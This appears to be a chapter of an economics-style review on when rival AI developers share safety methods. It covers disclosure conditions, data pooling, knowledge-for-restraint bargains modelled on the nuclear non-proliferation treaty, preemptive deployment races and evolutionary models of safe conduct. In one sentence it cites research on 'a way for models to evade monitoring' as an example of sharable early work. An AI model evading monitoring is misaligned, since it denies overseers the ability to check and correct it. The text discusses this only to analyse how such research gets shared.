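### Ideas that build on each other

Rivals sometimes exchange ideas without payment. This can be in their interest if each idea depends on the one before, because a firm that withholds an idea also loses the next one its rival would have had.

In a simple example, two firms compete for a share θ (theta) of their customers, and each has a monopoly over its own part of the rest. Serving a customer initially costs 1, which is also the most a customer will pay. Each idea cuts the remaining cost by a fifth. Only a firm that has heard the latest idea can find the next one, and it has an even chance of doing so. Price competition for the shared customers leaves a profit only for the firm with the lower cost, and that profit equals its cost advantage.

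Now one firm has the first idea. If it keeps quiet, it earns 0.2 from every customer. If it tells its rival, the two may pass improvements back and forth until one of them draws a blank, by which time the expected cost saving is 0.33. Both firms then have the same costs, so neither earns anything from the customers they share. If these are 20 percent of all customers, telling the rival is worth 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27, and the firm talks. If they are 50 percent, it is worth 0.17, and the firm keeps quiet. In general, the exchange goes on as long as

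p × b ≥ θ,

where p is the chance that a further idea follows and b is the value of each idea relative to the previous one. Here p × b is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The exchange begins only because hearing one idea makes the rival more likely to have the next. Otherwise, a developer would lose nothing by staying silent.

The same reasoning explains why rough ideas spread further than finished ones. Suppose the two firms have finished their exchange, and one of them could start another with a third firm, with which it also has 20 percent of its customers in common. It would have to share everything it had learned in the hope of getting one more idea back. With the numbers above, it would do so if it had one or two ideas but not if it had three or more.

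For safety methods, this implies that developers of similar ability would share early research, such as a newly discovered way for models to evade monitoring, if they expected rivals to respond with something useful. They would be less willing to share a finished technique that needs no improvement, or to share with a developer that is unlikely to contribute. The common danger makes exchange easier, since a developer benefits when a rival becomes safer, even if it receives no ideas in return. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2023) studies a similar choice, in which many firms decide how secretive to be and new technologies combine several ideas.

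### Sharing data with a competitor

Data is easier to measure than knowledge, and economists have worked out precisely when competitors would pool it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use the market model that Tsoy later applied to safety investment, in which ω sets how quickly a firm's costs fall with more data and σ is the similarity of the products. Two firms can agree to share all their data or none. If n is a firm's own data, n′ its rival's and N the total, the firm gains from sharing when

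(2 − σ)(1/n^ω − 1/N^ω) > σ(1/n′^ω − 1/n^ω).

The left side is the value of the firm's own lower costs. The right side is the cost advantage it gives up, which is positive only for the firm with more data.

The larger firm therefore shares only if its rival brings enough data. At ω = 1, the rival must hold at least about 24 percent of the total at σ = 0.2, 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and 39 percent at σ = 0.8. Firms with more similar products thus require a larger share from their rival. Harder learning tasks, in which costs fall more slowly as data grows, make sharing more likely, but the effect is small in these examples. At ω = 0.5, the thresholds for σ = 0.5 and 0.8 fall only to about 31 and 37 percent.

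If the firms can share part of their data, they bargain over how much. The firm with less data always shares all of it. Under Tsoy and Konstantinov's approximate formula, with σ = 0.5 and ω = 1, a firm with twice its rival's data shares about 27 percent of its own, and a firm with four times as much shares about 3 percent.

Applied to safety, this predicts that a leading developer will exchange methods with near-equals and keep them from developers far behind. Sharing with the developers far behind may prevent more disasters, since a weak competitor can be the one that takes the largest risks. The analogy is loose because a firm can hand over a quarter of its data, but a method often works only as a whole.

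Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*. They prove that some sharing agreement always makes every firm better off, provided that firms can share different amounts with each other. The firms in their analysis compete on the quality of their models instead of price. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its *precision*, the chance that a customer who visits it accepts its offer, and market share goes to the firms with higher precision.

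One family of data-sharing agreements raises every firm's precision by the same factor. If two firms have precisions of 0.60 and 0.50, and the combined data would lift the first to 0.66, the agreement gives the second just enough data to reach 0.55. With no other competitors, market shares stay the same, and both firms' profits rise by 10 percent because more visitors buy. Under one agreement in this family, firms have no reason to understate how much data they have. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, sharing was most beneficial when the prediction task was hard or the firms started with similar amounts of data.

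These data-sharing agreements need a trusted party to pool the data and hand out the right amounts. No such arrangement exists for safety methods, but the underlying idea still applies. Sharing hurts a developer only if it changes the developer's position relative to its rivals, so an exchange that improves both products equally hurts neither developer.

### A condition for disclosure

None of these models includes a disaster that harms both sides. The payoff function that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for races does include one, and a disclosure choice can be added to it. The condition below is an illustration based on that function, not a published theorem.

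The holder of a safety method has a safety level sᵢ and wins the race with probability P. Its rival has a safety level sⱼ. With enmity η, and with only the winner's system able to cause a disaster, the holder's payoff is

sᵢP + (1 − η)sⱼ(1 − P).

Disclosure changes two of these numbers. It raises the rival's safety level by a, and it lowers the holder's chance of winning by e, because the rival also receives the method's product gain. If nobody changes any other choice, the payoff after disclosure is

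sᵢ(P − e) + (1 − η)(sⱼ + a)(1 − P + e).

Subtracting the old payoff and rearranging shows that disclosure pays if

(1 − η) × a × (1 − P + e) > e × [sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ].

The left side is the value to the holder of making its rival safer. This counts only when the rival wins, and only to the extent that the holder cares about a safe outcome it did not bring about itself. The right side is the holder's loss from winning less often, which is the drop in its probability of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing.

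With sᵢ = 0.8, sⱼ = 0.6, P = 0.5, a = 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the holder's payoff without disclosure is 0.55. If disclosure lowers its chance of winning by 2 percentage points (e = 0.02), its payoff rises to 0.566, so it should disclose. If the loss is 8 points, its payoff falls to 0.539, so it should withhold. It breaks even at a loss of about 5.6 points. At an enmity of 0.9, its payoff without disclosure is 0.43, and disclosure with a 2-point loss reduces that to 0.420. The break-even loss is then only about 0.7 points.

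In the model, if the method has no product gain to pass on (e = 0), the holder does better to disclose whenever it cares at all about a rival's safe success (η below 1) and the rival has some chance of winning. As the product gain grows, withholding becomes the better choice, and this happens at a smaller gain when enmity is high. A developer that considers disaster far worse than losing has low enmity and would disclose almost any method. At an enmity of 0.1, it would disclose even if that meant losing up to 26 of its 50 points.

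The decision also depends on how much the method improves the rival's performance and how decisive the race is. Under the same model's logistic contest function, with η = 0.5 and a decisiveness of m = 6, a developer benefits from disclosing only if the improvement is below 0.037, on a scale where dropping every precaution adds 1 to performance. At m = 20 the threshold falls to 0.011 because a small gain in performance shifts the odds much more, so more decisive races discourage disclosure as well as care.

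The decision also depends on the holder's position in the race. At m = 6, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would disclose only if the rival's improvement were below about 0.022, while a laggard with a 20 percent chance would disclose at up to 0.116. The laggard gains more from making the rival's system safer because it is more likely to have to live with that system. The laggard's calculation also applies to a developer that publishes a method for four rivals, if all five developers are equally likely to win and the rivals are equally safe, since each developer then has a 20 percent chance. This assumes that having more competitors does not also raise enmity or make everyone less careful.

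### If the rival spends the gain on speed

The condition holds everything else fixed, but risk compensation by the rival would reduce a. Suppose the rival in the example trades half of its safety gain for speed, so that a is 0.05. At η = 0.5, the break-even loss falls from 5.6 points to 2.6. With the small product gain (e = 0.02), disclosure still raises the payoff, but only from 0.55 to 0.553.

The extra speed also helps the rival win, which makes e larger. If this adds 2 points to e, disclosure lowers the holder's payoff to about 0.544. A holder that prefers winning to losing has no reason to disclose if it expects its rival to use the entire safety gain to go faster. A method that can only make a system safer, and that the rival cannot trade for speed, is therefore easier to share than one that makes the next step up in capability less dangerous.

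### If both developers' systems can cause a disaster

When only the winner's system is in use, a developer with an enmity of 1 gets nothing from a rival's safety. It becomes different if both systems can do harm, as in the extension in which Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count. If both count equally, the probability of avoiding disaster is the average of the two safety levels whoever wins, and the holder's payoff is

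½(sᵢ + sⱼ) × [1 − η(1 − P)].

At η = 1, the holder's payoff in the example is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 before disclosure. Disclosure raises the average safety level from 0.7 to 0.75 and, with e = 0.02, lowers the holder's chance of winning to 0.48, so the payoff rises to 0.36. In this example, even a developer that finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster would disclose, because its own victory is worth nothing if the rival's system causes a disaster.

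The table gives the largest loss, in percentage points, that the holder would accept in its chance of winning, starting from 50 percent.

| Enmity (η) | Only the winner's safety counts | Both developers' safety counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any loss | any loss |
| 0.25 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 |

The right-hand column is closer to the present AI industry. Sharing the danger in this way made each player in the race model less careful, but it makes developers more willing to disclose safety methods. A developer that adds to its own safety gives up some of its own performance, while disclosure disadvantages it only through the product gain it passes on to rivals, which can be small.

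### Leaks and exchanges

A developer may not be able to keep a method to itself for long. If a withheld method has a chance β of reaching the rival anyway, the payoff from withholding becomes a weighted average of the original payoffs from withholding and disclosing. The possibility of a leak therefore doesn't change which choice is better, but it shrinks the difference between them. In the example with η = 0.5 and e = 0.08, disclosure lowers the holder's payoff by 0.011. If the method has an 80 percent chance of leaking, the expected loss is only 0.002, and a small benefit that the formula leaves out, such as a better reputation or an easier time hiring researchers, would be enough to make disclosure the better choice. This may be part of why companies publish methods that also improve their products, as OpenAI did with safe-completion training.

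Reciprocity raises the payoff from disclosure but does not by itself make disclosure the better choice. Suppose both developers in the example have a method that adds 0.1 to the other's safety and has a product gain worth 8 points. If they exchange methods, the product gains cancel, each developer's chance of winning stays at 50 percent, and its payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.625. But a developer gets 0.648 if it receives the rival's method and keeps its own, and 0.539 if it gives without receiving, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If the product gain is worth only 2 points, a developer that receives the rival's method and keeps its own gets 0.612, which is less than the 0.625 it would get by exchanging.

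## Trading knowledge for restraint

A developer that discloses a safety method may get nothing, a fee, or another method in return. A leader could also share some of what it knows on the condition that the laggard stops racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, work out when such a bargain can hold. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states compete to be first to develop *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its results are computed numerically rather than proved.

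### One period of the race

Each state has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader starts G units ahead. Every period has the same steps.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν (nu), which adds one unit to its stock.
3. Whether or not it discovers anything, its research causes a failure with probability φ (phi). A failure costs both states λ (lambda), as when a new system causes an accident that spreads across borders.
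4. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a chance θ (theta) of being transformative AI, which ends the race.
5. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge chooses how much of its lead to share, from nothing to all of it.

A unit of knowledge is worth α (alpha) per period forever. If only one state has it, that state gets the whole α, and if both have it, each gets half. Sharing a unit therefore reduces the leader's payoff by α/2 in every later period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. The winner of the race gains τ (tau) per period, and the other state loses κ (kappa). Using shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

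### The bargain and the threat behind it

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes one unit of older knowledge to the laggard, so the gap stays at G. The leader keeps only the final discovery, which wins the race. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends for good and both states act as they would have without it, which usually means racing.

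Both sides can gain when the leader shares knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint. The laggard spends nothing, and its knowledge grows almost as fast, on average, as if it did the research itself. The leader is certain to win, and both suffer fewer failures because only one state is trying out new technology.

The threat of renewed racing can sustain restraint even if firms share no knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms level with each other and with the safety threshold can keep to the safe pace forever if any departure starts a permanent race. The threat must be credible, and pacing must leave both firms better off than racing. These firms give up the same thing by holding back, whereas the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model gives up its whole chance of winning and so needs something in return.

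### How large the gap can be

When ordinary advances are worth little (α is small), a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research, so there is no race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. The laggard may stop without any help because its research is no longer worthwhile, or it may stop because the leader keeps sharing knowledge. The leader is willing to keep sharing if the laggard's failures would hurt it enough.

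If ordinary advances are worth more, the laggard will do research however far behind it is, since each discovery is worth its cost. The leader will share only if it is worried about losing, and it worries less as its lead grows. So the gap has to be small enough for the leader to share and large enough for the laggard to agree to the trade. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

In the worked case, α is 0.9, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of ending the race. Research imposes an expected failure cost of 0.25 per period on each state. Winning is worth 1 per period, losing costs 4, and payoffs lose 5 percent of their value each period. The table uses the model's payoffs to calculate how much each side gains by keeping the bargain instead of breaking it. The unit is the cost of one period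 of research.

| Gap | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The bargain holds |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | −1.3 | 7.8 | The leader stops sharing |

At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader does better by keeping its discoveries to itself and racing, since it will probably win.

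This bargain depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, then at any gap the laggard would accept the bargain but the leader would refuse, because losing is no longer bad enough to justify the trade. The Goldilocks result also requires frequent discoveries and a low chance that any one of them ends the race.

### Why a payment can fail

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out. A single large payment doesn't work without a court to enforce the deal, since the laggard can take the money and go on racing. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. At some point the laggard is so far behind that it would give up even unpaid, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing just before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying even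 earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start, so no deal is possible.

Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. The laggard is equally able to resume the race in every period, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Sharing knowledge does not always work better than making payments. Stafford and Trager find cases where only payments work, cases where both work, and cases where only knowledge works. The last arise when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, even a leader one step away from ending its payments may go on paying for so long that the laggard prefers to wait. They also mention letting the laggard use a system without learning how it works, as AI companies do when they sell access to a model online. They do not analyse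 this option, but it seems to share the weakness of payments, because the laggard learns nothing that would help it resume the race.

### Cheating that the other side cannot see

The model so far assumes that each state sees everything the other does. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It keeps receiving the leader's knowledge while it tries to overtake, and uses its own discoveries only once it chooses to reveal its research. A failure during secret research exposes the laggard, and the leader then ends the bargain. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. The bargain can survive if the race is likely to be long or if failures are frequent or damaging, because the laggard then does better to save money on research and rely on the leader's knowledge.

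In a second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one unit of knowledge at fixed intervals, whatever it has found. This can also be an equilibrium. But if the leader has a run of bad luck, the laggard can catch up, and the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader has run out of knowledge or is withholding it, so the bargain collapses.

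In each extension, only one side is unable to check on the other. Stafford and Trager do not examine a race in which neither side can check, which is closer to how rival AI companies work. They expect that real agreements will often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's main example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states with them agreed to share civilian nuclear technology. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states would soon increase greatly. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 are able to build them.

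The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged able to build a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final text of 1968 commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because the countries judged able to build a bomb were close enough to worry the superpowers, and most of the others were far enough away to prefer help with nuclear power.

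Historians disagree about whether this was a bargain. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced the weapons, and that it also helped some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to getting the treaty accepted. The results have been mixed. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and that North Korea did so after leaving.

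The treaty is a better guide to how a leader deals with weaker states than to how it deals with its main rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Neither superpower gave the other technology in return for restraint. Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources and technology to attract states behind the frontier into a safety treaty.

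### When the knowledge is a safety method

In Stafford and Trager's model, states cannot invest in safety, and the knowledge they share is AI knowledge in general. This can include ways to operate a system safely and policies for managing its social risks, but the model does not distinguish these from technical designs. Unlike the model's units of knowledge, a safety method that also improved its user's product would make that user's future research less dangerous.

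The product gain corresponds to α, the value of a unit of knowledge to the state that has it. Varying only α in the worked case shows how it affects the bargain.

| Value of each advance (α) | Gaps at which the bargain holds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None needed at large gaps, since a distant laggard gives up without help |
| 0.4 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 or 3 |
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 1.2 | None |

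A larger product gain lowers the maximum gap at which the leader shares, because a leader that is far ahead has more to lose by sharing. At a product gain of 1.2, the leader refuses to share even when the gap is 2.

A safety method with no product gain would also be a poor bargaining chip, because its holder usually does better to disclose it even without a return. The holder would want the laggard to have the method even if the laggard went back to racing, so a threat to withhold it would not be credible.

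The size of the safety gain also matters, because the leader shares partly out of fear of the laggard's failures. If both states in the worked case get a method that cuts the expected harm from research failures by more than about 30 percent, the leader no longer gains enough from keeping the laggard out, and no gap allows a bargain. Both states then do research instead of one. With a cut of 40 percent, the expected harm to each state is 0.30 per period, up from 0.25 before either had the method. This is risk compensation again, but here the laggard's return to the race uses up the safety gain.

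Safety research can also make restraint last longer, if its benefit ends when one side breaks the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly restarted would reach the frontier, and the more expensive the monitoring needed to deter it becomes. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if the countries also commit to matching safety research, so that the follower knows as much about safety as the leader. The matched research makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides, but the research ends if either side breaks the agreement, so it does not make a renewed race safer.

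Continuing help, such as regular updates or joint testing, could lapse like this, but a published method cannot, because the recipient keeps it. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge doesn't speed up capability research. A safety method that also improves the product might help the follower catch up faster after a secret restart, which would use up some of the extra months.

There is a precedent for sharing safety technology of little competitive value with a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recalls that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It argues that sharing AI safety solutions would likewise signal a wish to cooperate, and that other states would probably adopt them. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that more complex nuclear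 safety technology takes much more trust to share, because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

### Deploying in spite of a shared disaster

Stafford and Trager's leader shares partly because it fears the laggard's failures. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which fear of a disaster has no such effect. Two equally capable developers each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability s, its safety level, the system is safe and the developer wins a prize V. Otherwise both developers suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

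first to deploy: sV − (1 − s)D − I

the other: −(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Being first is therefore better whenever V is above I/s, however terrible the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, where each developer rushes to deploy a system although it expects to lose by doing so.

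If I = 1, s = 0.8 and D = 10, being first is better once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 3.75. With a prize of 3, the first to deploy expects to lose 0.6 and the other expects to lose 2. Raising D to 20 increases these expected losses to 2.6 and 4. The gap is still 1.4, so the greater danger doesn't deter either developer, and the suicide region widens.

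The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one developer does not deploy, the other will do so immediately and with the same safety level. Tan justifies this by saying the race is already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival may slow down too, and the size of the danger then matters a great deal.

Tan also considers a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Being first then has an additional value, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*:

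D × (own safety level − rival's safety level).

If the developer in the example thinks that its rival's safety level is only 0.7, the premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer prefers to be first no matter how small the prize is. A developer that fears a disaster more therefore deploys sooner. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified joining or speeding up the race by saying that it would be dangerous to leave it to others.

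Tan takes safety progress as given and does not discuss disclosure, but the formula implies that giving the rival a safety method can make the holder more willing to wait. If disclosure raises the rival's level to 0.8, the premium disappears and the holder waits until the prize is worth 1.25. Disclosure makes the rival willing to deploy sooner. Without the method, a rival that accepts that it is less safe has a reason to let the other developer go first, and in this example it would wait until the prize reached about 2.9. With the method, it is also ready to deploy at 1.25. The first deployment still comes later than it would without disclosure, because the holder would otherwise have deployed at once. If both developers believe that they are the safer one, a shared method helps only if it convinces each of them that the other will use it well.

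Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. Or the winner could promise the loser part of the prize. In the example, the loser's share would have to be 40 percent to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two developers combined.

### A broker for deals between labs

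These remedies need an authority that can compel developers. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) looks for a remedy that labs would join voluntarily. A broker would match labs that could profit from sharing computing power, data or discoveries in which they do not directly compete. Kapelko argues that such deals are rare today because it is laborious to find complementary assets, agree on intellectual property and check that the other side complies. The broker would do this work for a fee, and labs would use it as long as the fee was lower than both the cost of arranging the deal themselves and the gain from the deal.

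The deals would make the race more dangerous, because labs with more valuable technology deploy sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage (a Pigouvian tax), and the broker spends it on safety research. As that research accumulates, systems become safer and the suicide region shrinks until it disappears. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 30 percent. A lab that met a partner through the broker could save money by dealing with that partner directly next time, but the broker would then exclude the lab from all later deals.

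The scheme fails if too much of the research the broker pays for also makes systems more capable. Beyond a certain proportion, each additional deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how easily this could happen. Kapelko wants the broker to fund only projects whose results correlate little with general capability, but concedes that there is no agreed way to judge this for some research, such as interpretability.

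A further difficulty follows from Kapelko's formulas. For two equal labs, the fee is larger than the gain from a deal unless the prize V is above

(λ/μ) × (1 − s)D,

where λ is now the rate at which safety research removes danger and μ (mu) is the growth rate of the prize. If the two rates are equal and the other numbers are those used above for Tan's model, V must be above 2. The suicide region runs from 1.25 to 3.75, so in its lower part no lab would pay the correct fee. The greater the expected disaster, the larger the prize must be before the labs take part. Kapelko expects the gains to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin, but also says that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the damage, and without an estimate it is impossible to say what a correct fee would be.

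The labs in this scheme trade resources that make them stronger, and safety comes only from the fee. Kapelko does not consider trade in safety methods. By the same principle, a deal that reduced expected damage should carry a negative fee, so the broker would pay labs to exchange methods that only improve safety. If a method also improved products, the broker would have to compare the danger it removes with the speed it adds.

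### Whether knowledge can be counted

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader hands over one unit of knowledge at a time. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, objects that knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it, rather than being a commodity that one party can simply pass to another, and that the recipient learns different things from different parts of it. Rosenstock suggests replacing the single amount with a richer set of choices about what a developer shares and how.

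Stafford and Trager acknowledge that they have not studied how to measure research gains. They suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. A date is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the recipient can use the research.

The objection weakens two steps of the bargain in particular. The first is the assumption that shared knowledge is safe to use because the leader has tested it. A laggard that receives a training recipe without the experience behind it may apply it badly and cause the failure that the leader avoided. The second is the constant gap. If neither side can tell how much a disclosure is worth, they may disagree about whether the leader has kept its promise, and the threat of renewed racing could then punish an honest leader. The same doubt applies to licence fees that depend on a court's ability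 to verify what the leader disclosed.

But when knowledge comes in different parts, a developer can also choose which parts to share. OpenAI could, for example, explain how safe-completion training scores answers but withhold the training data that make the results good. If a developer can share the part that makes systems safer and keep most of the part that makes them sell, disclosure would take away less of its commercial advantage than a model with a single quantity of knowledge would suggest. The recipient may find it hard to tell whether it has the whole method or a deliberate selection.

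Rosenstock is mainly interested in how developers can credibly show good intentions, and argues that a costly signal is harder to fake. On this view, the product gain has a use that the bargaining models leave out. Almost any developer would give away a method of no commercial value, so rivals have more reason to trust a developer's other promises if it gives away a method its customers would have paid for.

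## Evolutionary models of safe conduct

Sharing safety knowledge at some sacrifice can build trust only if developers notice how their rivals behave. Han and colleagues examine this attention to rivals in their evolutionary models. Developers in these models cannot share safety methods, but the models can be used to work out how a shared method would change the rewards for being careful.

### A race in rounds

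In the main model of Han and colleagues, two developers race to complete W steps. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs c and moves it one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it v steps, with v > 1. (The papers write s for this speed advantage.) The market pays b in every round, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. With the paper's usual values, b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, the payoffs per round are as follows.

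| Payoff for one round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(v + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | vb/(v + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

In a single round, a developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. The reason to play SAFE is the *disaster risk* p, the chance that a developer that plays UNSAFE in every round loses everything it has earned. The chance is p/2 if it plays UNSAFE in half of the rounds, and zero if it always plays SAFE.

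In a short race, the prize matters far more than the payoffs from each round. Suppose safe developers need W = 100 rounds to finish and the prize is B = 10,000. Two safe developers finish together and get 5,000 each, so each earns 51 per round, including the 1 from the table. If only one developer is unsafe, it finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. It earns about 152 per round if it avoids disaster, while its safe rival earns 0.6. Two unsafe developers share the prize after 67 rounds, and each earns 77 per round if it avoids disaster.

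### How a strategy spreads

The three strategies are always safe, always unsafe and *conditionally safe* (start with SAFE, then copy the rival's last move). Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer, chosen at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number β sets how strongly a developer's success leads others to copy it. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying another that earns 10 more than it does, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

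Developers rarely experiment with new strategies, so the whole population, 100 developers in most of the calculations, usually follows one strategy. When a single developer tries another, the new strategy either dies out or takes over. The model predicts the share of time the population spends with each strategy. Of two strategies in a large population, the one that earns more when half of the developers follow each is more likely to take over from the other. Game theorists call this strategy *risk-dominant*.

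### Three zones of disaster risk

Both bounds in the paper follow from comparing shares of the prize. Count half of the prize, won at safe speed, as 1 per round. Two safe developers then get 1 each and two unsafe developers get v each, with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/v.

In a half-and-half population, a safe developer gets 1 from meeting a safe rival and almost nothing from meeting an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2v from a safe rival, because it takes the whole prize, and v from an unsafe one, again with probability 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads if

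p > 1 − 1/(3v).

For v = 1.5 the bounds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table gives payoffs per round in the short race, calculated from the model's full formulas.

| Disaster risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 122 | 62 | Unsafe conduct spreads, and both earn more by it |
| 0.6 | 51 | 61 | 31 | Unsafe conduct spreads, though both would earn more if safe |
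| 0.7 | 51 | 46 | 23 | Unsafe conduct spreads, though both would earn more if safe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15 | 8 | Safe conduct spreads, and both earn more by it |

Han and colleagues call risks below 0.33 the innovation zone, risks above 0.78 the compliance zone, and the range between them the dilemma zone. They recommend rules against unsafe conduct only in the dilemma zone. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows how sharply conduct changes near the upper bound of that zone. The population follows the always-unsafe strategy 81 percent of the time at a risk of 0.75 and almost never at 0.9.

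Within the dilemma zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 0.67 and a stag hunt above it. Between 0.67 and 0.78, unsafe conduct still spreads because a developer does so badly when it alone is careful. Adding developers raises the zone's upper bound, to 0.94 with five, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

The innovation zone is somewhat suspect because it results from counting payoffs per round, which makes the same prize worth 1.5 times as much if it arrives in two thirds of the time. Counting per round is reasonable if the developers go straight on to another race. But if they care only about the total, safety is better for the pair once the risk p reaches 1 percent, because two safe developers earn 5,100 each and two unsafe ones earn 5,133 × (1 − p) each. The comparison also leaves out everyone except the developers.

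### Why the length of the race matters

A strategy that starts cooperatively and then copies the other player does very well in many repeated games, but it achieves almost nothing in the short race. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one plays SAFE once and UNSAFE from then on. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, because both then move at the same speed. It earns about 2 per round, which is more than the 0.6 of an always-safe developer but tiny compared with the prize. Adding this strategy lowers the risk at which safety spreads only from 0.775 to 0.769.

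In a long race, payoffs depend much more on what developers earn each round than on the prize. If W is a million, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round. Falling half a step behind then makes no meaningful difference, and copying an unsafe rival protects a developer in every round but the first. Two conditionally safe developers play SAFE throughout.

In the model, outsiders may also discover an unsafe step, in which case the developer earns nothing in that round. The table shows the effect on the long race, calculated from the formulas of Han and colleagues with the same values of b, c and v.

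| Chance that an unsafe step is found out | Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones above a risk of | Always-safe conduct spreads above a risk of | Conditional safety spreads above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 |

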